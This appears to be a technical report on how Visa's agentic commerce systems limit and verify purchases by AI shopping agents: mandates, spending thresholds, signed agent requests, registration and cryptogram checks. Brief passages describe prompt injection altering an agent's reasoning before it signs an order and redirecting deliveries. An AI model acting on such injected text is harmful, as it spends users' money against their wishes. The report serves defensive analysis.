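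| Field | Required by Visa | Value for the running shoes | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate identifier | Yes | shoes-1 | Exact match |
| Decline threshold, amount | Yes | 150.00 | Whether a price is higher |
| Decline threshold, currency | Yes | USD | Exact match |
| Expiry time | Yes | 1797033600, meaning the start of 12 December 2026 (UTC) | Whether the time has passed |
| Description | Yes | Men's black running shoes, size 10.5, rated positively | Free text, so no exact check |
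| Quantity | No | 1 | Whether the number of items matches |
| Preferred merchant | No | Left blank | Whether the names match |
| Recurrence, for the whole instruction | No | Left out | A fixed word such as WEEKLY |
| Consumer prompt, for the whole instruction | No | Buy running shoes for up to $150 | Free text, so no exact check |

Visa calls the maximum amount the decline threshold. Software can compare a price with the threshold, or the current time with the expiry time, and get the same answer every time. It can't do this for the color, size or ratings, because the mandate has no fields for them. They appear only in the description, where some of the wording is vague. A rating of 3.8 stars from twelve buyers may or may not count as positive. Even "10.5" is ambiguous, since US and UK shoe sizes differ.

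A longer description could remove some of the ambiguity, and Basis Theory's *Allowances* permits up to 10,000 characters. But the extra detail helps only if a person or program compares it with what the agent is about to buy.

Quantity is a number, so it should be easy to check if the agent lists the products when it asks for a credential. Visa doesn't require that list, so there may be nothing to compare the number with.

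The preferred merchant is hard to check because the mandate contains only a name. The same shop might appear as "Smith's Sports" in the mandate and "Smiths Sports LLC" at checkout, and a fraudster could give a fake shop the right name. A web address would identify the shop better, but the mandate has no field for one, although Visa requires it when the agent asks for a credential. The guide also does not specify whether "preferred" means that the agent must use that shop or only that the user would like it to.

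Recurrence is meant for repeated purchases, such as a weekly grocery order. Visa doesn't explain in the guide whether the threshold resets each week. A user who approves weekly purchases for 13 weeks with a $150 threshold might be authorizing $150 or $1,950 in total. Basis Theory avoids the problem in its current system by rejecting any request that contains its old field for recurring purchases.

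### Tight and loose limits

A user who sets a $150 limit may mean the list price or the final bill, but the mandate has only one amount. The threshold most likely applies to the total, because the agent must give the total when it asks for a credential, while tax, shipping and handling are optional fields. With 8% sales tax and $8 for shipping, the $140 pair costs $159.20, so the agent can't buy it under a $150 threshold.

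The company could set the threshold at $160 to leave room for these costs. But the agent could then buy a $160 pair from a shop that charges no tax or shipping, which is more than the user wanted to pay, whether or not their limit included those costs. A company that adds such a margin should at least show the user the higher threshold before they approve it.

Choosing the expiry time involves a similar tradeoff. A month gives the agent time to wait for a sale, but it also gives anyone who takes control of the agent the same month. The guide mentions no maximum. In Visa's sample request, the expiry time is more than 18 months after the passkey check. Those values are placeholders, but a developer who copied them would create a very long-lived permission. Basis Theory doesn't let a company extend an expired limit, so the user has to approve a new one.

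Leaving the merchant blank lets the agent compare shops. Basis Theory calls its version of a mandate an allowance, and describes an allowance without a merchant as "a weaker mandate by construction" because the user approves only an amount and a deadline, and "whoever holds your API key chooses where the money goes afterwards." (An API key is a secret code that a company's servers use to identify themselves.) If the company names a merchant, Basis Theory fixes that merchant for the life of the allowance and passes the name to Visa as the preferred merchant. The company can't add a merchant to an open allowance later, so an agent that has found the right shop needs a new allowance to get the tighter protection.

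For a shopping list, the company must also choose between one broad mandate and several narrow ones. Another of Visa's sample customers asks an agent to buy everything on a list of school supplies for less than $100 in total. A single mandate for "school supplies" would let the agent spend $90 on a backpack. The company could prevent this by writing separate mandates of $50 for a backpack, $30 for notebooks and $20 for pens. But then the agent couldn't buy a $52 backpack even if the notebooks cost only $20, though the customer would probably be happy with that.

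Narrow mandates work only if Visa can tell which one a purchase belongs to, and the guide is unclear about this. The credential request has no field called a mandate identifier, but it has an optional agreement ID, which in Visa's sample matches the mandate identifier in the sample instruction. The sample also uses that value for the merchant's order number, so somebody may have just copied it. Even an agent that names a mandate could buy $45 headphones under the backpack mandate, because only the mandate's description excludes them.

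### Approval before or after the search

In Visa's developer guide, the customer gives approval before seeing any products, but in an example on Visa's product page, a cardholder called Julie picks a pair of shoes first and then uses her passkey. The order affects the spending limit because it determines how precisely the company can fill in the mandate.

By the time Julie approves, the agent knows the product, the shop and the price. If she had picked the $140 pair, the company could set the threshold to the final total of $159.20, name the shop, describe the exact model and have the mandate expire within the hour. If the agent went wrong the next day, it could not use this mandate.

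If the customer gives approval before the search, the company knows none of this. It has to set a threshold that covers any acceptable pair and an expiry time that outlasts the search, and it usually has to leave the merchant field open. That makes sense when the customer wants the agent to buy the shoes overnight on its own. In the guide's workflow, though, the customer comes back to choose a product and a card. The loose mandate saves them a second passkey check, but the agent still can't buy the shoes on its own.

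A company could combine the two by getting approval for $150 and then lowering the threshold to the exact total once the user has chosen. Since Visa requires new approval for any change, the user would have to use the passkey twice. Approving twice might be acceptable when buying a laptop but is probably too much trouble when buying shoes.

### One $150 purchase or several

Suppose the agent buys a $140 pair, including tax and shipping, and a software fault makes it order the same pair again before the instruction expires. If the threshold applies to each payment, both purchases pass and the user pays $280. If it applies to the total, the second purchase fails because only $10 is left. A mandate that ended after one purchase would also block the second order, but it would prevent the agent from buying anything more even if the first purchase had cost only $40.

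Visa's developer guide doesn't specify which of these is correct. It refers developers to a separate site, the API Hub, for complete descriptions of the fields. Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, a copy of this part of the guide for the bank's merchant customers, includes the link, and its address contains the word "internal". Visa may therefore have defined the threshold in documents meant for partners, but a developer who has only the guide would need to ask.

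The difference can matter even when the software works correctly. Visa's third sample customer wants a morning flight from Austin to Chicago with a checked bag, for at most $350. If the airline charges $330 for the seat and then $40 for the bag as a separate payment, the total is $370. A threshold that applies to each payment would allow both charges. A cumulative threshold would block the second, leaving the customer with a seat but no checked bag.

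Other companies' documents give some indirect evidence. Basis Theory's *Credentials*, which covers the company's deprecated system, includes a field for telling Visa after a payment whether the mandate is complete. The field would be pointless if every mandate ended with its first payment, so a mandate can probably cover more than one. This doesn't show whether the threshold is cumulative.

Nevermined (2026), a company that builds payment systems for AI agents, published a draft design in January that pairs each Visa instruction with a maximum amount per payment and a maximum number of uses. Its example allows ten payments of up to $100, so an agent could spend $1,000 in total. The intermediary that handles the payments has to count the uses. The design suggests that Visa doesn't stop an agent once it has spent $100 in total, but another company's draft is weak evidence of how Visa's system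 behaves.

Visa offers both kinds of limit in B2B Payment Controls, its product for company cards. One rule blocks any online payment above a set amount. A separate "Spend Velocity Rule" lets a company see how much of a limit a card has used.

Basis Theory treats the amount as a total and keeps the balance itself. Each time it issues a credential, it subtracts the credential's amount from the allowance, and it handles one request at a time so that two agents can't overspend by asking at once. After a $140 credential, a $150 allowance has $10 left, and Basis Theory refuses a credential for the second pair. Basis Theory says that Visa holds the mandate inside its network. Basis Theory may keep its own balance because Visa doesn't keep one, or because it wants the same behavior for Visa, Mastercard and the payment processor Stripe, all of which it supports.

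Basis Theory's method errs on the side of refusing purchases, because it counts the credentials it issues and can't see what merchants charge. If the shop has no size 10.5 and cancels the order, the $140 still counts as spent, and the user has to approve a new allowance to try another shop. Returning the money to the allowance would mean trusting the agent's company when it reports that a credential went unused. Basis Theory advises developers to wait until checkout and request a credential for the exact amount, which at least avoids using up the allowance on a guess.

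A cumulative limit also covers only one allowance. One card can have many allowances at once, each with its own balance. A user who has approved $150 for shoes, $350 for a flight and $100 for school supplies has given agents access to $600, though each approval may have seemed small.

A developer who connects directly to Visa should assume that the threshold applies to each payment until Visa confirms otherwise. A per-payment threshold doesn't limit how many purchases the agent can make, so the main protection in the instruction would be a short expiry time. The developer could also cancel the instruction after the first purchase, but a short expiry is simpler because Visa asks for evidence that the user approved a cancellation. A developer can also add its own counter, as Basis Theory has done, as long as the agent can't change it.

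### Who sets the limit

Visa mostly presents the limit as the user's choice. When Visa Intelligent Commerce launched in 2025, PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reported that users could set parameters such as spending limits. Visa's current getting-started page for developers refers to "consumer-approved purchase instructions", which is slightly different because a user can approve a limit that someone else set. The user may say $150, but the company's software writes the number into the mandate. If the software writes $1,500 by mistake, the user can catch the error only on the approval screen. A company could also suggest $500 by default, and many users would probably accept it.

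McKee's term "merchant-defined" may refer to a shop's own cap on purchases by agents, or it could come from how Visa uses the word "merchant". In its developer guide, Visa requires every business that runs a shopping agent to have a merchant ID or an organization ID. A Visa product page that offers these tools to merchants lists setting spending limits alongside capturing the consumer's consent. On this second reading, the merchant's software would define the limit and the consumer would approve it, so both descriptions would be correct.

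This second explanation fits the documented fields better, since an instruction has no field for a shop's cap. It remains an inference, and Connect may have controls that the older guide doesn't cover. If the explanation is right, the business that writes the limit may also be the one selling the shoes, which earns more when the customer spends more. The user's approval is therefore an important check on the seller as well as on the agent.

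Several parties can limit the same purchase. The amounts in the table are examples, and the last column shows whether each limit could still work if the agent ignored it.

| Who sets the limit | Example | Who or what applies it | Outside the agent's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer, by approving an instruction | At most $150 for running shoes | Visa, and an enabler if there is one | Yes |
| Developer, in the text given to the AI model | Never spend more than $200 | The model itself | No |
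| Developer, in separate server code | Request no credential above $200 | The developer's server | Yes, but the same company controls both |
| Merchant | Accept no agent order above $300 | The merchant's checkout | Yes |
| Cardholder or issuer, through the bank | At most $500 a week on the card | The issuer | Yes |

A spending limit in server code is much better than one the model has to enforce on itself, but it doesn't protect the user from a careless developer or an attacker who controls the whole server. To protect against them, the limit has to be in another company's systems.

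Basis Theory reports that when a company changes a limit, Visa holds the mandate, and the agent can't obtain a credential under it until the cardholder approves the new version. This applies even to reductions, so a user who lowers the limit from $150 to $100 but forgets the passkey check pauses the agent, which is a safe way for the process to fail. After the agent has obtained its first credential, Basis Theory no longer allows any change to the amount. A user who then wants a lower limit has to cancel the allowance and approve a smaller one.

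The bank's limits are the only ones in the table that can cover all of a card's allowances at once. Visa's Transaction Controls product enables banks to let cardholders set a spending limit or block online purchases, recurring payments or whole categories of merchant. Highnote, one of Connect's pilot partners, offers spending limits per transaction and per day, week, month, 90 days or year. These controls don't depend on the agent's company filling in a mandate correctly. However, a limit of $200 a week on the card would restrain a faulty agent but also block the cardholder's own grocery shopping, unless the bank can apply the limit to the agent's payment token alone.

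## Showing the merchant which agent is buying

Before the agent can buy the running shoes, the shop has to tell it apart from a hostile bot, which sends much the same requests for web pages. According to Visa's *From bot to buyer*, agent purchases often match the patterns that older fraud systems are set to block.

Websites have usually sorted automated visitors by IP address (the network address a request comes from) and by user agent, a line of text the visiting software sends to identify itself. Lohe and Allen point out in *Securing agentic commerce* that a bot can fake both. They write for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites and helped Visa develop an alternative, the Trusted Agent Protocol. Visa released the protocol in October 2025. Agents using it sign their web requests, so a merchant can recognize an agent by its key instead of by a name that anyone can copy.

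### How an agent signs a request

The agent's company has a pair of linked keys, like those behind a passkey. It keeps the private key and registers the public key with Visa, which lists it in an online directory. When the agent requests a page, its software copies certain parts of the request into a short text and signs that text with the private key. A general web standard, HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), sets the text's format.

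The example below adapts a request that Lohe and Allen published. Here the agent is checking out with the shoes, and the long random values are shortened.

```
POST /checkout HTTP/1.1
Host: shoes.example
Signature-Input: sig2=("@authority" "@path");
  created=1796472000; expires=1796472480;
  keyid="shopping-agent-1"; alg="Ed25519";
  nonce="e8N7S2MF..."; tag="agent-payer-auth"
Signature: sig2=:jdq0SqOw...:
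```

| Part of the request | Meaning | What it helps to stop |
|---|---|---|
| @authority and @path | The signature covers the shop's domain and the page | Reuse of the request at another shop or on another page |
| created and expires | Valid for eight minutes from noon on 5 December 2026 (UTC) | Use of an old request |
| keyid | Which public key to look up | An unregistered bot posing as the agent |
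| alg | The signing method | Nothing by itself |
| nonce | A random value for one use only | A second use within the eight minutes |
| tag | The agent intends to pay; for browsing, the tag is agent-browser-auth | Use of a browsing request at the checkout |
| Signature | The result of signing the text | Changes to anything the signature covers |

The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the time, the nonce and the tag. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and uses the public key to check the signature. If a dishonest shop forwards the agent's request to a competitor, the check fails because the competitor rebuilds the text with its own domain instead of the one the agent signed. The signed text also includes the times, the nonce and the tag, so an attacker can't turn a browsing request into a payment request by editing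 the tag.

A short time limit makes it easier to block repeated requests, because the shop has to remember each nonce only until the request expires. Cloudflare uses an eight-minute limit in TAPKit, its experimental toolkit for merchants. Lohe and Allen's original sample is valid for an hour, and its general-purpose tag would fail the tag check they describe in the same article, so developers should be careful about copying it.

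The signature in the example covers only the domain and the page, so someone could change the shoe size or delivery address in the body of the request without breaking the signature. The encrypted connection between the agent and the shop keeps outsiders from doing this, but a compromised program at either end still could. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes the check as ensuring that the request is unaltered, which is true only of the signed parts. The web standard also lets an agent sign a digest of the body, which would protect the order.

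The payment tag is also weak evidence that the customer approved a purchase, because the agent's own software chooses it and it contains no amount or proof of approval. Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* nevertheless treats it as a sign that the user has authorized a specific amount at the merchant. A shop can use the tag to keep browsing agents away from the checkout, but would be unwise to treat it as the customer's approval.

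How much work this creates for a merchant depends on who does the checking. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, called the protocol "no-code functionality" in an interview for VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. That is plausible for a shop that already uses Cloudflare, which planned a setting that admits all agents registered with Visa. Cloudflare estimates that a shop writing its own verifier would need one to two weeks, plus another week to fix integration problems. Cloudflare has an interest in making the task look hard, but its example is convincing. Visa's specification is ambiguous about one setting of a signing method, and the value in Visa's sample code differs from a common convention, so TAPKit tries both values.

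Merchants also have to decide what to do with unsigned requests. Cloudflare suggests starting in "shadow" mode, in which the shop records the result of each check but blocks no requests. The shop would then require signatures at checkout, and only later on product pages. Requiring signatures everywhere on the first day would turn away every agent that had not yet joined Visa's program.

### Identifying the customer and passing on the card

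A shop that recognizes the agent still doesn't know who the customer is or how they will pay. The protocol provides this information in two more signed objects, which Cloudflare's *Trusted Agent Protocol* calls the Consumer Recognition Object and the Agentic Payment Container.

The consumer object helps the shop recognize an existing customer. With the user's consent, it can contain an email address, a phone number or a loyalty number, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025). It can also contain a payment account reference, an identifier that links a card to its payment tokens but can't be used to pay. The shop could then add the shoes to the user's order history or apply a member discount. Visa describes sending this information as query parameters, which are part of the web address. A signature prevents changes to them but doesn't hide them from the shop's systems, and web servers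 often record full addresses in their logs. A shop that adopts the protocol should check that its logs don't contain customers' email addresses.

This object isn't a new identity check, as Didit, which sells such checks, points out in *Agentic commerce needs an identity layer*. If a thief takes over the user's account with the shopping agent, the shop may receive the victim's real email address with a valid signature.

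The optional payment object can hold a payment token or, according to Finextra's *Deep Dive*, a hash of the card details that the agent will type into the checkout form. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and the same data always gives the same code, so the shop could hash what the agent typed and compare the two codes. This would help if another company's agent had copied an unused credential, because that agent couldn't sign a matching payment object with the original agent's key. It would help only at shops that require the object.

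Cloudflare's sample checkout request to a shop lists the product, quantity, price, tax, shipping and delivery address, plus a payment token, its cryptogram and the token requestor ID. Unlike an ordinary checkout form, it also has a field for the electronic commerce indicator, the code that records how the cardholder was authenticated. The shop can pass the token and cryptogram to its payment processor as it would for Apple Pay.

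But the sample request has no field for the user's instruction. Visa says merchants need to know whether an agent carries "valid instructions from the user to make this purchase", yet a shop that received this request would see a $140 jacket and not know that the user had asked for running shoes. Including the instruction would let the shop catch the mistake, but it would also reveal that the user was willing to pay $150. The shop could use that to raise its price, which is a good reason to withhold at least the spending limit.

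The issuer doesn't learn from the shop's signature check that an agent is paying. Lobo (2025), a regional risk officer at Visa, writes in *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* that Visa is giving agent purchases their own transaction identifiers so that banks can apply different risk rules to them.

### Joining Visa's registry and leaving it

A company must register its agent with the Visa Agent Registry Service before it can use Visa Intelligent Commerce in production. When an agent visits a merchant, the merchant checks it against Visa's directory. Visa itself checks the agent's signature when a card credential is retrieved. A thief who stole only the signing key could pose as the agent to a merchant, but should not be able to obtain a card credential from Visa without the company's client certificate.

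Each approved agent receives its own key, according to VentureBeat. If so, the signature identifies an agent more precisely than the token requestor ID, which may cover several agents from one company.

To get approval, a company must join Visa's token and passkey services, complete the related certification programs and meet compliance and security requirements. The company starts in a test environment, moves to a second one for certification and then goes live, and Visa must approve each move. Lobo calls the vetting process "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks.

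Visa has said much less about what an agent must do well to be approved. When the protocol launched, Birwadker told VentureBeat that approved agents met Visa's "standards for trust and reliability" but did not detail the criteria or say whether Visa charged for approval. Visa also declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting usually took. A shop therefore can't assume that Visa has measured how often a registered agent buys the wrong product. VentureBeat raises the concern that Visa, as gatekeeper, could favor large technology companies over start-ups.

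Visa's getting-started pages explain how an agent joins but not how Visa removes one. Eco claims that Visa can revoke a key within minutes, but Visa's pages do not confirm this. Even if Eco is right, shops may keep accepting the key for longer. Cloudflare keeps copies of public keys to avoid fetching them for every request, and TAPKit can keep using its copies when Visa's directory is unreachable. A removed agent could pass a shop's check until the copy expired. Visa should be able to block credential retrieval sooner because it performs that check itself. A removed agent might therefore still be able to browse as a trusted visitor and use any credentials it already had, but not obtain new ones.

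### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with a registered agent's private key recently signed a request for this page on this merchant's site. A bot that merely calls itself ChatGPT can't produce one. The signature contains no approval from the user, so although Visa says a merchant can use it to verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act", the merchant has to trust that Visa and the agent's company checked that permission properly.

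The agent's software signs a request only after the agent has decided what to do. Lohe and Allen sketch a signing program that takes a web address, signs a request for it and sends the request, without checking the address against what the user asked for. Real agents may have more checks, but signing doesn't require them. If the user asked for shoes and the agent orders a jacket by mistake, its signature on the order will still be valid.

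The same applies to prompt injection, in which someone plants text where an AI system will read it to change what the system does. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) cites an analysis by Debi and colleagues of attacks on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which also relies on signatures. Cryptography could ensure that the system carried out a signed order correctly, but the injected text changed the agent's reasoning before it signed anything. Visa's protocol probably has the same limitation, because its agent also makes decisions before signing.

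A dishonest user can also misuse a legitimate agent. For instance, a reseller could send an approved agent to buy up a limited edition of the shoes, and every request would carry a valid signature.

Merchants therefore have reason to keep monitoring an agent after they let it in. In a partnership that Visa (2025) announced in December, Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, combines the signature check with its existing behavior analysis and bot protection. Birwadker also called for "continuous validation of agent behavior" in PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*. Monitoring could catch an agent that suddenly orders forty pairs of shoes, but it would be less helpful with a single jacket, which looks like a normal purchase to anyone who hasn't seen the instruction.

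### The other protocols Connect accepts

Connect also accepts the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Machine Payments Protocol. They were built mainly to organize a checkout or a payment, so they give the merchant different evidence about the agent and its user.

OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Under it, the agent opens a checkout session with the shop, updates it (to choose a delivery option, for example) and completes or cancels it. The shop keeps the official record of the basket and price. According to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), the agent pays with a token restricted to an amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. For the shoes, that could mean $159.20 at this shop in this session. These limits are indirect evidence that someone approved a payment, but they don't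 record what the user asked for. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes agent identification as something that card networks add to checkout protocols. A shop that wants Visa's signature check would therefore need the Trusted Agent Protocol as well.

The Universal Commerce Protocol, from Google and Shopify, also standardizes the checkout between an agent and a business. Visa's participation is meant to let any compliant agent buy from any compliant merchant, according to PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf*. Here too, the card networks' protocols supply the agent's identity. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling agents' obligations, groups the Universal Commerce Protocol with the Agentic Commerce Protocol as a means of authorization and checkout. A merchant could get stronger proof of approval from Google's separate Agent Payments Protocol,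 in which signed records set out the user's limits and the basket's contents, and the merchant signs the checkout it offers. This would make the order much harder to alter later, but as *Get In, Decide, Prove* notes, it would not show that the basket matched the user's request.

Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo developed the Machine Payments Protocol for software that buys from other software. When an agent asks a server for market data, for example, the server replies with a payment demand, the agent sends a payment credential, and the server returns a receipt. The protocol can tie the credential to one request, set an expiry time and prevent a repeated request from causing a second charge. It works with different payment methods, and Visa (2026) added support for cards in March. The seller can tell that it has received a valid payment for the request, but what it learns about the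 agent or the user's approval depends on the payment method. Proof of payment may be enough for a seller of two-cent data queries, but a shop selling $140 shoes that the customer might return probably needs to know more.

Connect can translate between these protocols, but it can't supply evidence that nobody collected, so a shop might receive a signed agent identity with one order and only a restricted payment token with the next. Merchants should find out which checks apply to each type of order before treating all Connect orders the same way.

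### Visa CLI and payment credentials as identification

Visa is also trying to identify agents by how they pay. Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, is a command-line tool, a program that people or other software control with typed commands. The Block's *Visa Crypto Labs rolls out command line tool for AI bot payments* (2026) reports that the first version appeared on 18 March 2026 as an experiment by Visa Crypto Labs. It let agents make card payments without API keys. The Defiant's *Visa Bets on Agentic Commerce With CLI Payment Tool for AI Agents* reports that it was in closed beta and that developers requested access through their accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The first uses included paying for image generation, music generation and market data.

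Without API keys, an agent doesn't have to open an account with every seller. But sellers also use those keys to tell customers apart and block the ones who cause trouble, so they need another way to recognize who is calling.

Cuy Sheffield, the head of Visa Crypto Labs, announced a new version of Visa CLI on 22 November. PYMNTS describes Visa as using payment credentials to verify agents. A working card credential can be decent evidence that a bank's account holder is somewhere behind the agent. It also makes posing as thousands of customers harder, since each one would need a way to pay. It is weaker evidence about the software, because a person can use the same card with several agents and a thief can use a stolen credential. This may be enough for a data seller that mainly wants to be paid, but a shoe shop that wants to know which agent is buying would still be better off with a signature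 from a registered key.

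## Checking each payment against the instruction

A shop that recognizes the agent still can't tell whether the cardholder agreed to this particular payment. On its product page for developers, Visa describes two checks that address this. When the agent requests a payment credential, Visa compares the request with the approved instruction. When the shop then requests authorization, Visa compares the shop's request with the agent's earlier one.

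The first check restrains the agent, which should not be able to get a credential for $400 under a $150 limit. The second restrains the shop and anyone who has copied the credential, but it compares the shop's authorization with the agent's request, not with the instruction. If the agent requests a credential for the wrong product and Visa issues it, the authorization will still match the request.

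According to visa/mcp, the code repository Visa opened for agent developers in November 2025, Visa also sets "network level controls" on a payment when it accepts a credential request. When the authorization reaches VisaNet, Visa's processing network, those controls should ensure that it comes from "the intended merchant for the correct amount". The issuer still makes its own decision, so a payment that passes both checks can fail for lack of funds.

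These descriptions cover the design of the checks, and Visa has not published figures on how many payments either one has stopped. Visa has apparently renamed the repository. In the newer version, visa/ai, Visa (2025) refers readers to a wiki for an explanation of how the platform works.

Documentation from CyberSource, a Visa-owned payments company, now provides better evidence that Visa's developer guide describes Connect itself. It covers a software kit that uses the same set of requests as the guide and calls the service "Intelligent Commerce Connect".

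### What the agent must tell Visa

To retrieve a credential, the agent identifies the card and the instruction and describes the payment. Visa requires the merchant's name, web address and country, the total, the currency and a reference code. The product's name, quantity and unit price are optional, as are the delivery address and the merchant's refund policy. The table shows what Visa would have to compare at each stage.

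| Detail | Approved instruction | Agent's credential request | Shop's authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Maximum, required | Exact total, required | Amount of the payment |
| Currency | Required | Required | Included |
| Merchant | Name only, optional | Name, web address and country, required | Name and line of business |
| Time | Expiry time, required | When the request arrives | When the authorization arrives |
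| Product | Free-text description, required | Name, quantity and price, optional | Normally nothing |
| Delivery address | No field | Optional | Not the full address, normally |

Visa can reliably compare the amount, the currency and the time, and it can compare the merchant's name if the user approved a particular shop. It can compare the description only if the agent chooses to list what it is buying.

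Even then, the comparison would involve judgment. A language model could probably detect that "rain jacket" doesn't fit "men's black running shoes, size 10.5". But Visa doesn't document such a check, and the check would rely on the agent's own account of the basket. An agent that added the wrong shoes by mistake may well list the pair it meant to buy. Shoe size doesn't have its own field, so the agent would have to put it in a free-form list of extra details.

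Visa's sample request lists ten balloons at $100 each but a total of $100, and the sample reply still has the status COMPLETED. The values are placeholders, so the example doesn't show what Visa checks or whether it would accept such a request from a real agent.

The instruction also lacks a delivery address, so if injected text causes the agent to send the shoes to a stranger, Visa has no approved address to compare with the new one.

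Visa can issue a credential, refuse, or require another identity check first. According to CyberSource, a successful request returns a signed package containing the encrypted credential, while a reply of PENDING means the cardholder must pass the additional check. CyberSource doesn't explain what triggers the check, but Visa could use it for an unusually large purchase, for example. Neither CyberSource nor Visa's guide describes the reply to a request that breaks the instruction's limits.

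### The cryptogram and how long it lasts

The cryptogram ties a payment token to a single use. Visa generates it, the agent passes it to the shop with the token, and the shop includes it in the authorization.

Visa's *Avoid Authorization Declines by Following the Requirements for Token Cryptograms* (2021), a bulletin for acquirers, requires a new cryptogram for every authorization and forbids merchants from storing one afterwards. Since 30 January 2022, Visa has declined payments that contain a used or stale cryptogram. The bulletin predates Visa's agent products, but it covers the type of cryptogram that the developer guide has the agent request, so the rule should apply to agents too.

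If a fault at the shop sends the same payment twice, the second attempt should therefore fail. The rule also complicates some legitimate retries. When an issuer declines a payment because of a temporary fault, the shop can't resend the old cryptogram, so the agent has to request a new credential.

It is less clear how long an unused cryptogram lasts. The credential request has an optional setting for the cryptogram's lifetime in minutes, which Visa sets to 10,080, or seven days, in its sample. Visa doesn't define the setting in the guide or give a default or maximum. Many nearby values are placeholders, and this one may be too, though somebody probably chose a full week on purpose.

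A credential valid for a week would suit a shop that reviews orders before charging for them, but it would also give a thief a week to use a copy. If Visa's second check works, the thief could use it only at the intended shop and for the right amount. An agent already at the checkout needs a credential that lasts only a few minutes.

The cryptogram's lifetime could also outlast the user's permission. If the instruction expires at the start of 12 December and the agent retrieves a credential an hour earlier, a seven-day cryptogram would last until late on 18 December. Visa does not specify whether it would decline a payment made between those two dates. In Basis Theory's *Payment Credentials*, a credential expires on the earlier of the two, but that doesn't show whether Visa would decline a late payment.

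Ordinary checkout forms have no field for a full cryptogram, so Basis Theory offers a card-like credential with a number, an expiry date and a single-use security code. Karkusha, in *Visa VIC vs UCP*, found the same three items in a sample shopping agent that Visa published. The security code in Basis Theory's example has three digits, which leaves only 1,000 possibilities, so a thief who had the token number might try to guess it. The controls on merchant and amount are therefore especially useful for payments through a form.

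Karkusha also found that the sample agent stores the current credential in a single variable shared by all users, so two people checking out at once could end up with each other's credentials. Karkusha builds tools for a competing approach, but the code quoted in the article clearly shows the flaw. Because the sample agent connects to only one shop, checking the merchant wouldn't catch the mix-up, but checking the amount would, unless both baskets cost the same.

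A cryptogram also can't stop an agent from requesting another one. If the connection drops before a credential arrives, the agent's software will probably try again. Basis Theory treats each attempt as a new purchase unless the developer attaches a label, called an idempotency key, that marks it as a repeat. With the key, Basis Theory does not issue a second credential, but it also can't return the lost one, and the amount still counts as spent.

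### Testing the checks on a pair of shoes

In the following example, a user has approved the purchase of running shoes for at most $150, until the start of 12 December. At shop A, the agent finds a $125 pair, which comes to $142.60 with $10 in tax and $7.60 for shipping, and requests a credential for that total. In the table, "documented" means Visa has publicly described a rule that leads to the outcome, and "inferred" means the outcome is likely but rests on an assumption about how Visa's system works.

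| What happens | Expected result | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A charges $142.60 | Passes Visa's checks | Documented | Merchant and amount match the agent's request |
| The agent requests $168 instead | Visa issues no credential | Inferred | Requests must match the instruction, but Visa doesn't list the fields it compares |
| Shop A charges $155 | Visa declines | Documented | The agent requested a different amount |
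| Shop B presents the token | Visa declines | Documented | Shop B isn't the intended merchant |
| The agent requests a credential after the expiry time | Visa issues no credential | Inferred | Visa requires an expiry time but doesn't describe how it enforces it |
| Shop A charges after the expiry time, using a credential issued before it | Unclear | Unknown | Visa doesn't specify which expiry time applies |
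| The shoes are the wrong size | The payment goes through | Inferred | No documented check covers the size |

The two inferred refusals are fairly safe assumptions. Visa named the amount field "decline threshold", and a limit with an expiry time would be pointless if the agent could ignore both.

The $155 charge may not be handled as labeled, because Visa doesn't define "the correct amount". Charges can differ slightly for harmless reasons, such as a shop recalculating the tax once it knows the full address, so Visa may allow a margin. If the margin were 10%, shop A could charge up to $156.86, and the $155 payment would pass even though the user approved only $150. Visa could prevent this by also comparing the authorization with the decline threshold, but it hasn't said that it does. If Visa instead required an exact match, it would decline a $135 charge from a shop that had dropped the shipping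 fee, even though nobody would object to the payment.

### Recognizing the same shop twice

Visa can decline shop B's payment only if it can tell the two shops apart. The agent identifies a shop by its website's name and address. The acquirer sends the authorization request and has its own identifiers for the merchant. A shop may trade under one name and take payments under its parent company's name, and either the marketplace or the individual seller may charge for an order placed on a marketplace.

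Visa acknowledges the problem on its product page, saying that a mechanism "must be available" to link the agent's identifiers for a merchant with those in the authorization. There appears to be no public announcement that this mechanism exists. The rule that stops shop B is documented, but there is no public evidence of how well it works.

The credential request has an optional field for the merchant's acquirer-issued ID, which would make the match much easier, but an agent filling in a guest checkout form has no obvious way to find that ID. It could more easily supply a merchant category code, a four-digit number for the type of business, which Basis Theory forwards to Visa when a client provides it. The code would help Visa distinguish a shoe shop from an electronics shop but not from another shoe shop. A directory of web addresses and merchant IDs, maintained by acquirers, would be more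 precise, but keeping it current for every online shop would take a lot of work.

Strict matching would make Visa decline legitimate purchases whenever a shop's two names differ, and the user would probably blame the shop or the agent. With loose matching, a criminal could open a shop with a similar name and try to charge copied credentials there.

If the user has approved a specific merchant, Basis Theory rejects any credential request that names a merchant, even the same one, so that the agent can't switch to another. If the user hasn't specified a merchant, the request must name one.

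None of this protects the user from a fake shop that fools the agent. The agent would give Visa the fake shop's details, and the charge would come from that same shop, so the two would match.

### Orders that take more than one payment

Visa's checks suit a purchase with a single payment and a total that the agent knows in advance, but many purchases don't work that way. Merchants can make later charges without the customer's involvement, under terms the customer accepted with the first payment. Visa's guide to stored cards gives examples such as damage fees, back-ordered goods and installments. According to Visa, these merchant-initiated payments do not include cryptograms, so the single-use rule can't limit them. Visa has not said publicly whether its controls on merchant and amount cover them.

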